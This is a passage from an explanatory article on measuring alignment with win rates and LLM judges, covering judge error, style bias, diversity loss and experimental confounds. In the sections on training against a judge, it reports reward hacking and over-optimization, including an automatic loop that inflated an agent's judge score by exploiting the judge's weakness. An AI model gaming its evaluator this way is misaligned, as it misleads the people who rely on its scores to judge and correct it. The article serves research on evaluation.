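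5. It reports the raw win rate, the human win rate and the combined estimate, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on prompts with a clear human winner. Fiedler recommends giving intervals for these rates too, and making a weaker claim when they are poor.
6. It runs the alternative annotator test on the 100 prompts with three labels. The result doesn't affect the combined estimate, but it helps the group decide whether to rely on the judge alone for minor decisions, such as choosing between checkpoints of the same model.

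If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the margin of error will be about 5 points, compared with nearly 6 for the human labels alone. The group could then clearly distinguish a true win rate of 60% from 50%, but not one of 53%. To halve the margin, it would need about four times as many prompts and labels. If the group later adds a third method, it will have to collect new labels for that comparison, because the judge's error rates may differ.

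## What a higher win rate establishes about alignment

Even a corrected win rate only estimates how often people prefer one system's answers. Papers on alignment methods usually draw a larger conclusion from it, that one method aligns models better than another. That step depends on four premises:

1. The judge's verdicts track human preferences, even on answers from a model trained to please such a judge.
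2. Human preferences track the aims of alignment, such as truthfulness, harmlessness and following instructions.
3. One answer per prompt represents the system.
4. The training method caused the difference, and not the data, the tuning effort, the temperature or the random seed.

Using people as judges would secure only the first premise. A human win rate depends on the other three as well.

### The case for win rates

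Win rates are cheap to measure. In *AlpacaFarm*, 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 with crowd workers and $12 with simulated judges. At those prices, testing 20 checkpoints on the 805 evaluation prompts would cost about $4,800 with people and $190 with the judges. Verdicts are also fairly repeatable, and the simulated judges ranked systems almost exactly as people did. The choice of prompts mattered little. On 200 real requests from demo users, the judges' win rates for 11 systems closely matched those on the 805 prompts (r² = 0.97).

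Judges and people can also agree about a model after reinforcement learning. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four judges each preferred the trained model to its starting model in 57% to 62% of comparisons and the starting model in fewer than 17%. A majority of human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%. If ties count as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 71% by the human majority vote and 75% by the judges' majority vote. The human test was small, and the raters were not experts.

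### Training against a judge

A reward model or judge is only a proxy for human preferences. Training against it usually improves answers at first, but if training goes too far, the proxy's score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. This is called over-optimization.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective, p₀·exp(r/β), shows how it can happen. Suppose half of the starting model's answers have a quality of 8 out of 10 and nearly all the rest have a quality of 6. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in 10,000 has a quality of only 2, but the reward model wrongly gives it 10. A smaller β means stronger optimization:

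| | Share of wrongly scored answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| β = 1 | 0.1% | 7.76 | 7.75 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.1% | 7.99 | 7.90 |
| β = 0.2 | 81% | 9.63 | 3.11 |

If this reward model were tested on pairs of the starting model's answers, the error would appear in about one pair in 5,000, so the reward model's accuracy would look perfect. Moderate training with it would also improve the starting model. But with β = 0.2, most of the trained model's answers are of the kind that the reward model gets wrong.

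Real reward models have many smaller errors, so the decline is usually more gradual. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the proxy's score and true quality grows along predictable curves as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the gap's growth, but each round helps less than the one before. DPO has a similar problem.

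*AlpacaFarm* observed over-optimization with human raters. The team trained reward models on human preferences and then optimized harder against them by running more PPO steps or choosing from more samples. The reward kept rising, but the human win rate rose only up to a point and then fell. When GPT-4, with a single prompt, both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the win rate did not fall. In that setup, best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

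That GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so its agreement rate didn't reveal the problem. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent human labels produced a worse reward model, whereas GPT-4's verdicts varied much less. The two experiments show that an evaluation with one consistent judge can miss the point at which a team should stop training. They don't show that people rejected the same answers GPT-4 approved, because the experiments trained different models.

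In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the grader in place of people. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 grades, then trained three chat models by reinforcement learning against the smaller judges. Most of the chat models eventually got the top grade from the judge that trained them, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

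A small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict the results of training against it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded directly scored 0.88, but training against it gave poor results. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before grading scored 0.86, and gpt-oss-120b's grades kept rising when it was the training judge. Those high grades were also misleading. Benchmark judges have given high win rates to answers with no useful content. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers, so adding a second, stronger judge does not remove the need to read a sample.

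Over-optimization can happen without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that modified an AI agent based on a judge's scores. One score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real improvement, because the loop had found a weakness in the judge on its own.

Training changes which of a judge's errors matter, so human labels have to cover answers from the final models. A judge can look reliable when checked against labels on answers from the starting model or an early checkpoint, then become unreliable as training continues.

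### Human preferences and the aims of alignment

People can prefer an answer that is worse by the standards of alignment. A reader who can't check a medical claim may choose a confident false answer over a cautious true one, and a language-model judge that predicted this choice perfectly would also choose the false answer.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined whether judges' preferences agree with results on more direct tests. They first compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The rankings from LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. The ranking from Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, had a correlation of only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's.

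Human votes on Chatbot Arena also had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with the two collections, so a judge that matched people better would close only part of the gap. These correlations are imprecise because a correlation of 0.40 across eight models has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. The benchmarks also test different things, so some disagreement is expected.

Feuer and colleagues then combined 19 existing tests, with about 152,000 questions, into SOS-Bench. Its three parts cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to compare versions of Llama-3-8B after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO, always with the same set of preferences for DPO. The table shows how many points DPO added or removed:

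| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Each DPO model scored higher on Arena-Hard but lower on world knowledge than its SFT version. Instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so none of the changes in them is clear. Safety improved substantially only with Magpie. Feuer and colleagues propose calling one model better aligned than another if it does better on all three of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. By that standard, none of the DPO models was better aligned than its SFT version.

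The standard is debatable because SOS-Bench uses world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, on the argument that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model that forgets some facts can still be honest by admitting that it no longer knows them. A direct test can therefore fail to measure what it is meant to measure, just as a win rate can. The experiment also covers only one small model and one preference dataset, and mainly one algorithm.

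To find out what influences a judge's overall score, the team also asked for separate grades on five criteria. Across the models, the style grade had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall score, since a judge's overall assessment of an answer may influence the style grade it gives.

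Altering the answers is a better test of what causes a change in score. The researchers made one important fact wrong in each of a model's answers, which lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The change in tone is larger, since it affects every sentence and the factual error may affect only one. People might also mind the tone more than an error they don't notice. Even so, 13% is a small drop for an error on an important point.

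The judge in that test was GPT-4o mini. The best judges in the 2026 audit were much better than GPT-4o at picking the correct answer on JudgeBench, so they would probably notice more of the altered facts. This doesn't establish how heavily they would count an error against a polished answer, but a team can test that by planting errors in its own answers.

### One answer for a whole system

A win rate doesn't penalise repetition, so a system that always gives the same good answer can win every comparison. Suppose system A always suggests the same idea, with a quality of 8. System B chooses at random from ten ideas, three with a quality of 9 and seven with a quality of 7. A wins 70% of comparisons. A user who asks for ten answers gets one distinct idea from A and, on average, between six and seven from B. There is a 97% chance that at least one of B's ideas is better than A's.

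*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 31.9% to 48.7%, while the number of different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of different four-word sequences hardly changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%, so a win rate and an n-gram score alone would not have revealed the loss. The paper's own method, Darling, avoided the loss by multiplying the quality reward by a diversity score. It reached a win rate of 55.2% with 5.49 different answers.

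Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 of these requests and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

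This similarity between models would not show up in any win rate. If A and B both give the same stock answer, the judge has to choose between them on small differences, which is when position bias is worst. Choosing the winning system would not help someone who wanted a different idea.

It is less clear how unusual these similarities are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with similarities between answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the original data with a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 under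 a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two or three times the share in the stricter comparison, a much smaller gap than the unrelated requests suggested.

In the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, models asked for a metaphor about time appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each answer by its metaphor and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. In answers from 15 mostly newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%.

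Neither study compared the models with people, who might favour the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They did confirm that each model's answers resembled one another, with an average similarity of 0.805 for the newer models. When the prompt asked for a startling image or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

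A single verdict per pair can also hide differences between users. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from language models, reward models and judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating where raters disagreed most and where answers were similar in quality.

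Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus random error, and the two have the same standard deviation. The score's correlation with quality is then 0.71. If a researcher keeps only answers of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of quality halves, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the judge's error hasn't changed. Whatever the cause of the drop, the scores are less reliable for the close comparisons typical of alignment methods.

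Some newer papers evaluate several answers per prompt and also use direct tests. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer differently depending on a role number in its prompt. Its evaluation includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The trained model's average on seven such tests was 10.3 points higher than the starting model's. The trained model gave 40 different names when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, up from 18 before training. The model's large gain in embedding diversity is weaker evidence, because the training reward was a distance between sentence embeddings.

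### Separating the method from everything else

Even if method A's system is better, the method may not be the reason. The two systems may have been trained on different data, and data can matter more than the method. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, Arena-Hard scores after SFT alone were 4.3 with Tulu-SFT-Mix, 9.2 with UltraChat and 18.0 with Magpie. That range of almost 14 points is larger than DPO's gain in two of the three cases. If a paper compared a new method applied to the Magpie model with an older method applied to the Tulu model, the effect of the data would be mistaken for an effect of the new method.

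The obvious control is to give both methods the same starting checkpoint, prompts, preference data and reward model. But a method's advantage may depend on what came before it, since the same DPO data added 22.8 points after Magpie and 4.6 after UltraChat. A general claim would require testing whether the advantage holds from several starting checkpoints.

Tuning effort is harder to see in a finished paper. Suppose a team tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the older method. If all the settings are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will appear about 3.7 points better than average. Testing the chosen setting again on new prompts removes this false advantage. But 20 attempts may also find settings that really are better, so both methods need the same number of attempts. The settings should also be chosen on prompts that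 the final comparison doesn't use.

Because of over-optimization, one method can be ahead after 500 training steps and behind after 1,000. A fair comparison would use a stopping point for each method based on its results on separate prompts, preferably with human labels. It should also cover several temperatures.

The random seed determines the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. Suppose the win rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each method is trained once, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, however many prompts the evaluation uses. With five runs of each method, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. The usual confidence interval for a win rate omits this variation because it treats the trained models as fixed.

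*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* meets many of these conditions. All its methods used the same starting model, 10,000 prompts and quality reward, and the paper compared Darling with ordinary reinforcement learning at several temperatures. But each method was trained only once at each model size. Among the older methods, ordinary reinforcement learning had a win rate of 48.7% on AlpacaEval and a variant that rewards unlikely answers had 45.6%, an order that a new seed could plausibly reverse. Darling led ordinary reinforcement learning by 6.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1 with the 70-billion-parameter one, and a lead that appears in two separate training runs is less likely to be luck. Darling also omits a normalisation step that is standard in this type of reinforcement learning, so a further comparison that changes only the diversity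 reward is needed to show whether that reward caused the lead.
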